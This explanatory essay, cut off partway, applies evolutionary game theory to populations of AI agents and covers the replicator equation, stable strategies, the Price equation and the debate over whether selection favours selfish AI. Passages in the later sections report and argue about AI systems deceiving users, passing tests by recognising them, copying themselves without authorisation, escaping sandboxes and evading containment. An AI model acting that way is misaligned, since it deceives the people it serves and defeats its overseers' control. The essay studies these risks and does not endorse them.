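# How Evolutionary Game Theory Applies to Populations of AI Agents

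## What evolutionary game theory says and what it assumes

Evolutionary game theory is the mathematical study of how the mix of behaviours in a population changes when the success of each behaviour depends on how common the others are. Biologists developed it in the 1970s to explain how animals fight. Economists and philosophers later adopted it to study customs and conventions, and researchers now apply it to populations of AI agents.

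The central idea of evolutionary game theory is older than the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) traces it to the biologist R. A. Fisher, who asked in 1930 why so many species have about as many males as females, even where most males never mate. Fisher reasoned that when males are scarce, a male can expect more offspring than a female, so parents who produce sons have more grandchildren. Sons then become more common, and the advantage shrinks until the numbers are even. Each sex has an advantage only when it is rare, which biologists call frequency dependence. This makes evolution resemble a game, in which the best move depends on what the other players do.

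### Games, payoffs and shares

A game, in the mathematical sense, is a list of what each player can do and what each combination of choices pays. The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. The police hold two suspects in separate rooms, and each can stay silent (cooperate with the other suspect) or confess and incriminate the other (defect). Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Evolutionary game theory*, a review of the field, use these numbers, which stand for reductions in the sentence, so that more is better:

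| Own choice | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

A player who defects gets 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects, so defecting is better whatever the other player does. But if both defect, each gets 1, when each would have got 3 if both had cooperated. Classical game theory assumes that players know the payoff table and reason about it, and it predicts that both will defect. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a situation where no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

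The evolutionary version of the game keeps the payoff table but doesn't assume that players reason about their choices. A strategy is a rule that says what an agent does in a game, given what it has observed. This game has only two strategies, always cooperate and always defect, but a strategy in a repeated game might be "do what the other player did last time". A payoff is the number an agent receives for one interaction or a series of them. Fitness is the rate at which a strategy spreads by copying. A strategy's population share is the fraction of the population that uses it.

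Payoff and fitness are different, but the simplest models set them equal. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, defended this for animals. Applying game theory to people requires putting money and injury on one numerical scale, which is awkward. For animals, such a scale already exists, at least in principle, because food, wounds and lost time can all be measured by their effect on reproductive success. This defence does not automatically extend to anything that does not breed.

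### The replicator equation

Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker proposed the standard equation of motion for such a population in 1978. Write x for the share of a strategy, f for its average payoff against the current population, and f̄ for the average payoff of everyone. Then

dx/dt = x (f − f̄).

In words, a strategy's share grows in proportion to its payoff minus the population average, and shrinks if that difference is negative.

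In a population of 90% cooperators and 10% defectors who meet at random, each member meets a cooperator nine times in ten. On average, a cooperator earns 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7 and a defector earns 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6. The population average is 0.9 × 2.7 + 0.1 × 4.6 = 2.89. The cooperators' share therefore changes at the rate 0.9 × (2.7 − 2.89) = −0.171, and the defectors' share grows at 0.171, since the two shares must add up to one.

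The cooperators' share keeps falling. When it is x, a defector earns 1 + x more than a cooperator, and the share falls at the rate x(1 − x)(1 + x). That rate is 0.375 when x is one half and 0.099 when x is one tenth, because change is faster when there are plenty of both types. The share approaches zero, and the average payoff falls from nearly 3 towards 1. Selection in this model favors strategies that earn more than the others, even when their spread lowers the average payoff.

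Textbooks give different forms of the equation, which matters when checking figures. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also divides by the average fitness, which would turn 0.171 into about 0.059 if agents have no fitness apart from the game. Dividing changes the speed of change but not its direction or the resting points. *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (2024) derives the divided form from the Moran process, a model that copies one member of a fixed-size population and removes one at each step. The paper notes that, in this form, change is fast when average fitness is low and slow when it is high.

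Because the right-hand side contains x as a factor, a strategy with share zero stays at zero. A population of only cooperators would cooperate for ever, because there are no defectors to copy. Ethan Akin proved in 1980 that if every strategy is present at the start, even in a tiny share, any strategy that does worse than one particular alternative against every possible opponent dies out in the long run.

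### When is a strategy safe from invasion?

The equation describes how a population changes over time. An older tool tests only whether newcomers can disturb a settled population. Maynard Smith and Price introduced it in *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (1973) to explain why some animals hold back in fights. Many male snakes wrestle without using their fangs, and mule deer stags refuse to strike an opponent who exposes his flank. The usual explanation was that restraint is good for the species. Maynard Smith and Price wanted to know whether it could also be good for the individual animal.

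Their answer rests on the evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS: a strategy that, once nearly everyone uses it, no rare alternative can invade. Write E(S, T) for the payoff to strategy S against strategy T. S is an ESS if, for every alternative T, one of two conditions holds:

- S does better against S than T does: E(S, S) > E(T, S); or
- the two do equally well against S, so that E(S, S) = E(T, S), but S does better against T than T does against itself: E(S, T) > E(T, T).

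When T is rare, nearly all encounters are with S, so success depends first on how each strategy does against S. If they tie, the rare encounters with T determine which does better. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defection meets the first condition because a defector among defectors earns 1, while a cooperator among them earns 0. Cooperation fails it because a cooperator among cooperators earns 3, while a defector among them earns 5.

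The second condition is easy to overlook, as an example from the 1973 paper shows. Maynard Smith and Price simulated 2,000 fights for every pairing of five strategies. Hawk always fights dangerously. Mouse never does, and flees from anyone who does. Bully attacks but backs down when its opponent hits back. Retaliator fights harmlessly unless its opponent fights dangerously, in which case it does too. Prober-Retaliator does the same but occasionally makes a dangerous move unprovoked. Hawk is not stable, because both Mouse and Bully do better in a population of Hawks. The paper calls Retaliator an ESS because no other strategy beats it, and adds that Mouse does equally well. But Retaliator and Mouse never provoke each other, so in the paper's table the payoff is 29.0 whether they meet their own type or the other. Both conditions are therefore ties, and Retaliator narrowly fails the formal definition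 of an ESS on the paper's next page. As a result, Mouse can drift upwards unopposed, and once it passes 7% of the population, Prober-Retaliator, which exploits Mouse, takes over as the main type.

A game can also have more than one ESS, or none. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters must cooperate to catch a stag, but either can catch hares alone. Roca and colleagues give a hunter 6 for hunting stag together, 1 for hunting stag alone, 5 for hunting hares while the partner hunts stag, and 2 when both hunt hares. With these payoffs, each choice is stable once it is common, and the population ends up with whichever choice more than half its members make at the start. Rock-paper-scissors is a game with no ESS.

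### Hawks and doves

Sometimes the stable outcome is a mixture of strategies. The usual illustration is the Hawk-Dove game, a two-strategy relative of the 1973 simulation. Two animals contest a prize. A hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt, and a dove retreats as soon as the other attacks. Suppose the prize is worth 4 and an injury is worth −6. Two hawks are equally likely to win or be injured, so each gets (4 − 6)/2 = −1 on average. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 4 and the dove gets 0. Two doves share the prize and get 2 each.

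A lone hawk among doves earns 4 while the doves earn 2, so hawks spread when they are rare. Doves also spread when rare, because a lone dove among hawks earns 0 while the hawks earn −1. If h is the share of hawks, a hawk earns −h + 4(1 − h) = 4 − 5h on average and a dove earns 2 − 2h. These are equal when h = 2/3. Under the replicator equation, the share of hawks falls when it is above 2/3 and rises when it is below. In general, the stable share of hawks is the value of the prize divided by the loss from an injury, provided the loss is larger.

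At the stable point everyone earns two thirds, a third of what an all-dove population would earn.

Maynard Smith observed that such a mixture can take two forms. Two thirds of the animals may be hawks for life, or every animal may play hawk with a probability of two thirds. The arithmetic is the same for both. For software, the practical difference is whether the population runs two programs or a single program with a random element.

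### Imitation in place of birth

Strategies can spread through a population without parents and offspring. In the social reading of the theory, the same people stay in the population and change their strategies by copying others who seem to be doing better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one such rule, which the economist Karl Schlag analysed in 1998. Each player picks another at random and compares their payoffs from the last round. If the other player earned more, the first switches to that player's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference.

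The rule reproduces the earlier figure for the population with 90% cooperators. A cooperator picks a defector one time in ten, and the defector's payoff is higher by 4.6 − 2.7 = 1.9 on average. Since cooperators make up 0.9 of the population, the net flow into defection is 0.9 × 0.1 × 1.9 = 0.171, times a constant that sets the speed. Schlag showed that the rule yields the replicator equation in general. The imitators don't need to know the payoff table, or even that they are playing a game.

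Payoff needs a different meaning here, though, because it no longer stands for offspring. According to the encyclopedia, the social reading is safe where payoffs measure something that everyone wants more of and that outsiders can compare between individuals, such as money. Imitation can also mislead, according to the same source, since a strategy may be doing well only because of who is around at the moment, and people cannot imitate a strategy that nobody uses.

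Under a more sophisticated rule, which goes back to George Brown and John von Neumann, players know every possible strategy and move towards those that would beat the current average, including ones nobody has tried. Josef Hofbauer and William Sandholm showed in 2011 that populations following this rule can still keep strategies that are worse than some alternative in every situation. A result proved for one rule may therefore fail for another.

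### What the theory takes for granted

Roca and colleagues list four assumptions behind the replicator equation: an infinitely large population, random meetings, no mutation, and change that is linear in the payoff difference. The list grows to seven when it includes the ESS and is spelled out for agents that are not animals.

1. Copying is faithful: a copy does what its original did. *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (2010) puts this at the base of the equation, in the form that offspring inherit the strategy of their parent.

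2. Copying is proportional to payoff. Twice the advantage means twice the rate of growth. Agents that all copy the single top scorer would follow a different equation.

3. The population is very large, so that luck averages out and shares move smoothly. In a small population a worse strategy can take over by chance. The size of the payoffs starts to matter as well, according to *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026). Doubling all of them leaves the path of the replicator equation unchanged, but in a finite population of imitators it strengthens selection relative to chance.

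4. Matching is random, and each agent plays enough games for its payoff to reflect the whole population. If like tends to meet like, results can change a great deal. In a game about dividing a cake, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, equal division evolves from about 62% of starting points under random matching, and almost always once the correlation between partners reaches 0.2. Playing too few games matters too. In the Stag Hunt, one model in which players copy after a single match ends in joint stag hunting, where models in which everyone first plays everyone end with hares.

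5. Mutation is rare and undirected. The replicator equation has none, and the definition of an ESS allows a few mutants of one kind at a time. Theorists have a standard repair for random copying errors, the replicator-mutator equation, which adds a table of fixed probabilities that one strategy turns into another; as *On equilibrium properties of the replicator-mutator equation in deterministic and random games* (2019) explains, the original equation is the special case without errors. This is why Roca and colleagues consider the assumption harmless. The repair does not obviously cover an agent that studies its rivals and rewrites its strategy to beat them.

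6. The set of strategies is fixed. A strategy is stable only relative to a list of rivals, and a sixth entry in the 1973 simulation could have upset the ranking of the five.

7. The game is fixed. Payoffs stay put while the population evolves. Maynard Smith and Price noted how much hangs on this: if one dangerous move caused serious injury nine times in ten and not one time in ten, Hawk would become an ESS.

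Biologists have worked with most of these assumptions for fifty years, usually as approximations that they know how to correct. Some seem to fit software better than they ever fit animals (a copied file, for example, is identical to the original), but others seem to fit it much worse.

### What a population of AI agents can be

Developers use "agent" to mean a language model, a program that generates text, equipped with tools and some freedom to act, while game theorists use it to mean anything that selects actions according to a strategy. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) state in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* that they use the game theorists' meaning.

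A group of AI agents playing games with one another is an evolving population only if some behaviours spread at the expense of others and payoffs influence which ones spread. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* compares five fixed language models with a theoretical population of imitators. As the payoffs grew, unconditional defection became less common in the models' pooled behaviour and more common among the imitators. The paper rightly treats the two as different objects, because selection acts in the imitating population while the language models do not change.

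Researchers have used at least four kinds of population. The first consists of learning programs, which adjust their behaviour by trial and error. The "population" can also be the set of actions available to a single program. Each action's share is then the probability that the program picks it, and rewarded actions gain probability while the others lose it.

Another kind of population consists of instances of one model, where an instance is one running copy with its own context. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) starts with agents that all run on the language model Kimi-K2, divided equally into three types. It then applies the replicator equation to their payoffs to see whether deceptive behaviour would drive out cooperative behaviour.

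Agents can also share a model and differ in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran populations of 20 such agents, all on Claude Sonnet 4.6, through 25 rounds of arithmetic problems. Agents with reworded copies of the most profitable survivors' prompts replaced those that went bankrupt. Average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in a market that fined wrong answers, and fell from 37% to 10% in one that charged for output length. This is clearly selection, but hardly a game, because an agent's earnings depend on its own answers and not on the other agents' prompts. In evolutionary game theory, this is the special case without frequency dependence.

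Finally, whole models can compete for users. Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users, each with an assistant built on one of three models and told to be either Collective or Selfish. The assistants played games in which individual and group interests conflict. Each user then compared results with a random peer and tended to copy the peer's model and attitude if the peer had earned more. In the larger groups, the simulations converged on mostly Selfish assistants and low total payoffs. The copying rule resembles Schlag's, except that the chance of copying rises with the payoff difference along an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. The simulation also differs from the textbook version because users copy a choice of product and an instruction, without ever seeing the strategy their assistant plays.

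## What copying and inheritance mean for AI agents

A population evolves by selection when its members differ, copies resemble their originals, and some kinds leave more copies than others. The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out these conditions, called variation, heredity and differential fitness, in 1970. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich note in *The Selfish Machine?* that Lewontin first described them in terms of the bodies and behaviour of organisms, then dropped the reference to observable traits in 1985. The later wording is not limited to living things.

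Heredity asks for less than exact copying. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, requires only that each version be similar to the one before it. He takes this from the Price equation, a general formula for how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz).

Here z is an individual's value of the trait, w is the number of copies it leaves, and Δz is the difference in the trait between those copies and the original. A bar or an E marks an average over the population. The covariance, Cov, is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies, so the first term on the right measures selection. The second term measures how copying changes the trait.

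Suppose 50 of 100 agents have a line in their system prompt that tells them to check their answers. Operators copy each prompt with the line 1.2 times on average, and each prompt without it 0.8 times. The next generation then has 60 agents with the line and 40 without, so selection has raised the share by 0.1. If somebody also adds the line to four of the 40, the share rises by a further 0.04, which is counted in the second term of the Price equation. But if operators write every new prompt from scratch and half of them happen to include the line, the second term is −0.1 and cancels the first. The share stays at 0.5 because the new prompts inherit nothing from the old ones, however successful those were.

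The replicator equation has only the first term, because it assumes that copying is exact. For AI agents, the size of the second term depends on what passes from one agent to the next.

### Four inherited units

An animal inherits genes, but an AI agent has at least four things that somebody could copy, and it can belong to a different lineage for each.

| Inherited unit | Who makes the copy | What the copy keeps | What ends the lineage |
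|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer, or anyone who has the file | Everything the model learned in training, but no conversations | Deletion of the last stored file |
| Fine-tuned descendants | Whoever trains the model further or merges it with another | Most of the parent's abilities, with some habits changed | Deletion of every file in the family |
| System prompt | An operator, a program or another agent | The wording, but not the model that reads it | Nobody runs, stores or rewrites the text |
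| User's choice of model | Another user who imitates the choice | The product's name, and perhaps an instruction | The last user leaves, or the provider withdraws the product |

A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds, can be copied so exactly that heredity is nearly perfect. This leaves little variation for selection to act on. Boudry and Friederich compare this with DNA. A cell makes about one error per 100,000 letters when it copies DNA, and at most about one in ten billion remains after proofreading and repair. Those few errors give evolution new variants. A computer file can be copied many times without any errors, and Boudry and Friederich count most computer viruses as only marginal examples of evolution because they multiply without varying. A million instances of one model don't vary either. Selection can spread that model at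 a rival's expense, but it has no variants from which to build a better one.

Fine-tuning supplies the variants by training a finished model further, usually on a narrower body of examples, so that the result keeps most of the parent's abilities. Developers can also store the changes in a small add-on file, called an adapter, or merge two models, which gives the result two parents. Companies copy one another's methods as well. Boudry and Friederich argue that this sharing mixes the lines of descent until natural selection "loses traction". That seems too strong, because bacteria also pass genes between lineages, as they acknowledge, and still evolve resistance to antibiotics very efficiently. Such transfers make it harder to tell which model descends from which, but a single trait can still spread because it is advantageous.

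Hendrycks goes further and counts models trained from scratch as descendants, because developers reuse architectures, data and training environments. These models have new weights but inherit the training recipe.

System prompts have the shortest generations, since anyone can rewrite one in seconds. In the market simulation by Pilgrim and colleagues, prompts were the inherited unit and the model stayed the same. If an operator moves a prompt to another model, the new agent inherits the text but may not inherit the behaviour.

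A model can spread without anyone copying a file when people see that someone else's assistant does well and switch to it, as the simulated users of Willis and colleagues did. Boudry and Friederich accept that markets like this meet Lewontin's conditions, since products differ, new ones descend from old ones, and buyers make some lines flourish and others disappear. Inheritance is unusual here, though, because a provider can change the model behind a product's name overnight, giving all its users a new trait they did not choose.

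The outcome of a competition can depend on which unit an observer follows. Hendrycks uses the example of web browsers. Microsoft issued the last version of Internet Explorer in 2022, after users had deserted it, and moved to Edge, a new browser built on the technology that underlies Google's Chrome. Microsoft's line of browser products continues, but Edge carries on the code lineage of Chrome rather than that of Internet Explorer.

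### Why the end of an instance is not the end of a lineage

An instance that shuts down after answering one question doesn't change its lineage, because the weights and the system prompt remain on file and the next request starts a new instance from them. The shutdown is closer to the death of a skin cell, which doesn't affect what an animal's children inherit, than to the death of a young animal, which leaves no descendants.

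Selection favours instances that try to stay switched on only if running longer leads to more copies of their weights or prompt. A bankruptcy rule created that link in the simulation by Pilgrim and colleagues, but a chat service has no such rule.

Boudry builds an argument on this difference in *What Does AI Want?*. A moth with deceptive wing markings has descendants because the markings work, but he writes that a deployed language model's propagation does not depend on whether it deceives anyone. He cites the engineer Eric Drexler, who holds that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, and that whole systems face no pressure to survive. The argument holds for single instances but fails when users choose between models. Hendrycks points out that a product can win customers by being useful or by merely appearing useful. If an assistant attracts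 more users by exaggerating the quality of its work, deception does affect the model's propagation, even though no instance gains anything.

### Traits acquired in use

Animals generally do not pass on through their genes what they learn or suffer during life. A blacksmith's children, for example, do not inherit arms strengthened by hammering. AI agents have no such barrier to passing on acquired traits. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a 2026 research announcement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, lists among the differences from biological evolution the ability to inherit acquired traits and to improve by design without waiting for a lucky mutation.

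AI agents can pass on what they learn through ordinary files. An agent that finds a way round a software fault can record it in a memory file, and if its operator gives that file to the next instance, that instance starts with the knowledge. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) describes a research system called Continual Harness, in which an agent revises its own prompt, stored skills and helper agents, as well as its memory, during one uninterrupted run. It can also combine these revisions with updates to the underlying model.

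Inheritance still requires that somebody or something saves the change. Whatever an instance works out in a conversation is lost when the conversation ends, unless it goes into a prompt, a memory file, a tool or the training data of a later model. Mistakes and bad habits are passed on in the same ways as useful lessons. If a trait spreads because every agent writes the same note to its successors, it spreads without selection, and all of the change comes from the second term of the Price equation, the transmission term.

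*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) compares training to an organism's development, in which one individual changes, and compares the choices of developers, users and regulators to selection, in which some systems spread and others disappear. Suppose a company finds that its model flatters people. It can train the habit out of the model, which is development, or replace the model with a less flattering one it already has, which is selection and, unlike development, requires a population of alternatives.

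The line between development and selection depends on which unit is inherited. If a company trains ten candidate models and releases the best one, each model develops during training, and selection happens when the company chooses among them. Saved memories blur the line further, because a new instance can inherit what an earlier one learned.

### Does selection favour selfish AI?

Lewontin's conditions are easy to meet. Whether meeting them is dangerous has been disputed since March 2023, when Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published a paper arguing that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. He reasons that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competing companies and armed forces will adopt whatever works, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.

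A system is "selfish" in this sense if it behaves in ways that spread its own information at others' expense, whether or not it has a motive for doing so. A lion does this when it kills another male's cubs so that their mother will mate again. Hendrycks argues that competition could favor selfish AI agents. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can and a little more, so it will sometimes earn more, and rivals will copy it. Even if some developers build considerate systems, he argues, others will build less considerate ones that displace the considerate ones. He also expects this to happen fast, because the pace depends on the number of generations, and software can pass through a great many in one human generation. He allows that worldwide coordination could remove the competition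 and with it the selection.

The mechanism depends on how much the extra options earn. If customers, courts and regulators make a caught lawbreaker lose more than it gained by breaking the law, the agent with the weaker rule earns less, and the agent with the stricter rule is copied instead.

In their reply in *Philosophical Studies*, Boudry and Friederich don't dispute that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they argue that this tells us little. They use a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who proposed in 2009 to place evolving populations in a "Darwinian space". Each dimension measures one way a population can be more or less like the textbook case: how faithful the copying is, how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than accident, and how smoothly small changes lead to better designs. A population of finches is close to the textbook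 case, while slime molds and empires are further from it.

Boudry and Friederich argue that direction by intelligent agents is the dimension that matters most for AI. People foresee some effects of a change before they make it, and they decide which systems to release. Boudry and Friederich prefer to compare AI to domestication, which they define by who controls reproduction. Dogs vary, inherit traits and differ in how many offspring they leave, so they meet all of Lewontin's conditions. Yet breeders made many of them meek and obedient by preventing aggressive animals from breeding. Boudry and Friederich conclude that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses, showing that it applies to AI in the broad sense, which includes breeding, but predicting selfishness from its effects in the narrow sense, where nobody chooses which individuals reproduce.

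This objection shows that selfishness does not follow directly from Lewontin's conditions. It does not show that the resulting agents will be safe, as its proponents acknowledge, because an army that breeds lethal machines has also domesticated them. Human control also does not guarantee that people get what they want. In simulations by Willis and colleagues, the larger groups had low payoffs.

Boudry and Friederich recognise that markets can produce results nobody intended, but they point out that flying has become much safer even though airlines compete hard. This is partly because passengers avoid airlines with bad records and partly because states regulate the industry. Pan Am went bankrupt after the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed its security failures and led to costly settlements. Nuclear power, they argue, also became safer. They grant that AI has far more uses than a reactor, so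 regulators cannot list all the ways it may fail, and that engineers understand its inner workings less well. They do not think either difference makes selection blind. The examples show that competition can reward safety, but in both industries accidents are visible and people can trace them to a company. Customers cannot punish a company for failures that are hard to notice or to trace back to it.

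They also concede that if AI systems came to copy themselves without human supervision and compete for computing time and money, the systems would have "gone feral" and Hendrycks's prediction would be reasonable. All sides still accept this.

### Breeders, ecosystems and imperfect control

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels think this is closer than Boudry and Friederich suppose. In *Evolvable AI: Threats of a new major transition in evolution*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026, they call a system evolvable if its components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment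 and human control weakens.

Their evidence for what happens in ecosystems comes partly from digital organisms. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a long reply to the paper, describes Tierra, a closed digital world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Over many generations, Tierra produced parasites, and then parasites of those parasites, though nobody had intended either. This is good evidence that cheating needs neither intelligence nor intent. It is weaker evidence of how quickly anything similar would happen to large models, whose copies need far more computing power than a short program does.

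Müller and colleagues give two arguments against taking comfort from domestication. One is that farmers bred animals for traits such as milk yield, which don't affect whether a cow can escape, whereas developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which may make them harder to control. Boudry replies that people have selected chess programs for ability for decades without making them any less obedient. But chess programs hardly test the claim, because they can only propose moves, while an agent with access to a web browser and other computers can use its abilities to interfere with its controls.

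The other argument, from Müller and colleagues, is that any imperfect attempt to contain an evolving AI system will select for the ability to get around it. Antibiotics similarly select for resistance, because they kill most bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply.

Some invented numbers illustrate how strong the effect can be. Suppose a sweep destroys 99% of the copies of a self-copying program but only half the copies of a rare variant that hides better, and each survivor makes 100 copies before the next sweep. The ordinary program maintains its numbers, while the variant multiplies fiftyfold each time. If the variant starts as one copy in a million, it makes up about 86% of the population after four sweeps. If the programs cannot reproduce between sweeps, the variant's share still rises, but its numbers halve each time and it dies out. The antibiotic argument therefore applies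 only when the defenders don't control copying, as they do in a breeder scenario.

Müller and colleagues think this kind of control is weakening. Anyone can copy and modify models whose weights are public, and many different people then decide which variants to keep. A company may select for docility, a downstream platform for engagement, and a criminal for skill at attack. Müller and colleagues also cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system in which agents rewrite their own code and the rewritten versions join an archive of potential parents.

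Boudry disputes both examples. Quillette, an online magazine, published a version of his essay in May 2026 as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*. On open weights, he argues that medieval farmers were still breeding their crops even though there were thousands of them with different tastes. Different tastes may even prevent any single type of AI from taking over. He is right that people still set the fitness criterion in the Darwin Gödel Machine, because success there means solving programming problems that people have chosen. On open weights, he shows that humans do the selecting, but Müller and colleagues are concerned that nobody can stop a lineage that one of those humans favours.

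Boudry condensed these points into a PNAS commentary, *Domesticated, not feral*. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026), published in PNAS on 2 July 2026, argues that breeders of complex AI can judge only by outward behaviour, and that behavioural tests will miss rare catastrophic failures. It also appeals to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious and irreversible harm. Boudry has since answered that breeders relied on outward traits for thousands of years, and that precaution also does harm, such as the deaths from air pollution that followed when countries avoided nuclear power.

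The reply about outward traits overlooks that an AI system, unlike a cow, might behave differently because it recognises a test. Boudry and Friederich had considered a system that understands the selection criteria and hides its motives. They objected that such a system must already be selfish, so the argument assumes what it should explain. That is a fair point about where selfishness comes from, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to know whether the tests still work. Boudry also cites a claim by the writer Will Rinehart that competition has led to models that score better on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. But scores would rise whether models had become better behaved or only better at passing the tests.

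Parts of this dispute will not yield to evidence. Whether breeding deserves the name of natural selection is a matter of words, as Boudry and Friederich themselves say, and how much to pay for precaution is a matter of policy. Four premises are empirical:

- The market rewards systems that harm people other than their users.
- Selection for ability makes systems harder to control.
- Behavioural tests miss traits that matter.
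- AI systems can copy themselves, with inherited differences, where nobody can stop them.

### How close are AI systems to copying themselves?

In their reply, Müller and colleagues cite two papers on AI systems that copy themselves. Pan and colleagues (2025) report that AI systems replicated themselves without an explicit prompt to do so. Air and colleagues (2026) report that language models made unauthorised copies of themselves by exploiting security weaknesses in the computers that hosted them. Müller and colleagues state that this ability is not yet a product of evolution, but that it would allow a transition to the ecosystem scenario.

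Copying is only one component. An exact copy on a new computer adds no variation, so it belongs with the computer viruses that Boudry and Friederich call marginal. A successful copy also doesn't show how long the new instance could pay for computing power or stay hidden from people who want to remove it.

In another letter to PNAS, Rana and Singh propose an assessment that covers more of the cycle, to determine whether an agent system can become a lineage. Assessors would ask whether the system can create new instances by itself, whether prompts, memories, adapters, tools or code persist from one instance to the next, whether anything modifies them, whether rewards, markets or evasion favour some variants, and whether the system can reach browsers, cloud computers or other outside resources. Rana and Singh would also require developers of high-impact agents to keep records of descent for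 prompts, memories and merged models, and to forbid agents from acquiring cloud computing on their own. They do not report having assessed any system this way.

AI agents can escape the environment meant to contain them without starting to evolve on their own. A feral lineage would require copies that outlast the escape, inherit something from the escaped instances, and make further copies. In July 2026, during a security evaluation, agents running on OpenAI models broke out of a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate them, and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A reader commenting on Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* took this as proof that the boundary between domesticated and feral had collapsed, but the escape alone doesn't show that the agents started such a lineage.

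If a lineage did establish itself, Boudry expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has run for decades without catastrophe. He adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts extinct. But parasites need their hosts, while the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's announcement stresses competition for shared resources, where the winner may not need the loser. Boudry acknowledges that early humans wiped out several species of large animal, but he thinks feral AI would be different because it would face domesticated AI on the human side.

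### A human and an AI as one inherited unit

The biologist Paul Rainey has considered the opposite arrangement, in which the copying of AI becomes tied to human reproduction. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) starts from a small number of events that "alter the units of evolution themselves". For example, two microbes that had each reproduced alone merged to form the complex cell from which all animals and plants descend, and afterwards neither could reproduce alone.

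Rainey and Michael Hochberg argue that humans and AI could one day function as a single evolutionary individual in this sense (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, *Between Cooperation and Convergence*). The 2023 article *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* describes a possible form of inheritance, in which the contents of parents' AI devices pass to the devices their children inherit. An AI that made its family thrive would then leave more copies because the family would have more children, and selection would act on the human and AI together.

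The institute itself calls the idea speculative, and people don't currently use AI models in a way that fits it. Millions of unrelated people use the same model and can switch to another next week, so the number of children a family has barely affects which model spreads. According to the proposal, family size would matter only if copies passed mainly from parent to child and differed from family to family.

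### Which unit suits which question

A company may run a million instances of one model under 40 different system prompts. If prompts are the inherited unit, this population has 40 types and may evolve within hours. It has only one type if the unit is the weights, so selection has no variation to act on.

Treating the weights as the unit of copying suits questions about theft, escape and shutdown, because anyone who has the file can restart the lineage. Exact copies of the weights cannot accumulate changes, so researchers who want to know whether a disposition such as deceptiveness builds up over time have to follow fine-tuned descendants and successive versions. The arguments about domestication apply mostly to these descendants and versions, because a developer decides which version becomes the parent of the next.

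System prompts and the memory files that agents pass on are useful for studying quick adaptation within one service. They are by far the cheapest unit for experiments, but also the one for which the assumption of faithful copying is weakest. Users' choice of model is useful for studying markets and conflicts between individual and group interests. In this case, copying happens by imitation, the population consists of people, and a model can still gain share even if it harms everyone except its own user.

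## When learning agents follow the replicator equation

A program that learns by trial and error can follow the replicator equation without copying anything, if the shares in the equation are the probabilities with which the program picks its actions. Computer scientists call these probabilities the program's policy. This correspondence has been proved for a few learning rules, which makes it the most exact link between evolutionary game theory and AI. But most modern training violates at least one of the conditions the proofs require.

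### Rewards in place of offspring

The simplest such rule is Cross learning, which John Cross proposed in 1973. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. When the learner picks action j and receives reward r, it makes two changes:

- the probability of j rises by r(1 − π(j)), where π(j) is its current probability;
- the probability of every other action i falls by r π(i).

The other probabilities together fall by as much as j's rises, so the total stays at one. Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin proved in 1997 that this rule becomes the replicator equation when the learner takes very small steps. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning*, a 2015 survey of the field by Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues, also presents the proof.

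It starts with the average change in one round. Write u(i) for the average reward of action i. With probability π(i) the learner picks i, and the probability of i then rises by u(i)(1 − π(i)) on average. With probability π(j) it picks some other action j, and the probability of i falls by u(j)π(i). Adding these up gives

E[Δπ(i)] = π(i)u(i)(1 − π(i)) − π(i) Σ π(j)u(j), summed over every j other than i,

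which simplifies to π(i)[u(i) − ū], where ū is the learner's average reward over all its actions. This is already the right-hand side of the replicator equation, but it holds only on average, and a single round can move the learner a long way in either direction.

The remaining step removes the luck. Multiply every change by a small number α, the learning rate, and let one unit of time contain 1/α rounds. The total average movement per unit of time stays the same. The variance of each round's change is proportional to α², and there are 1/α rounds, so the total variance is proportional to α and vanishes as α shrinks. What remains is

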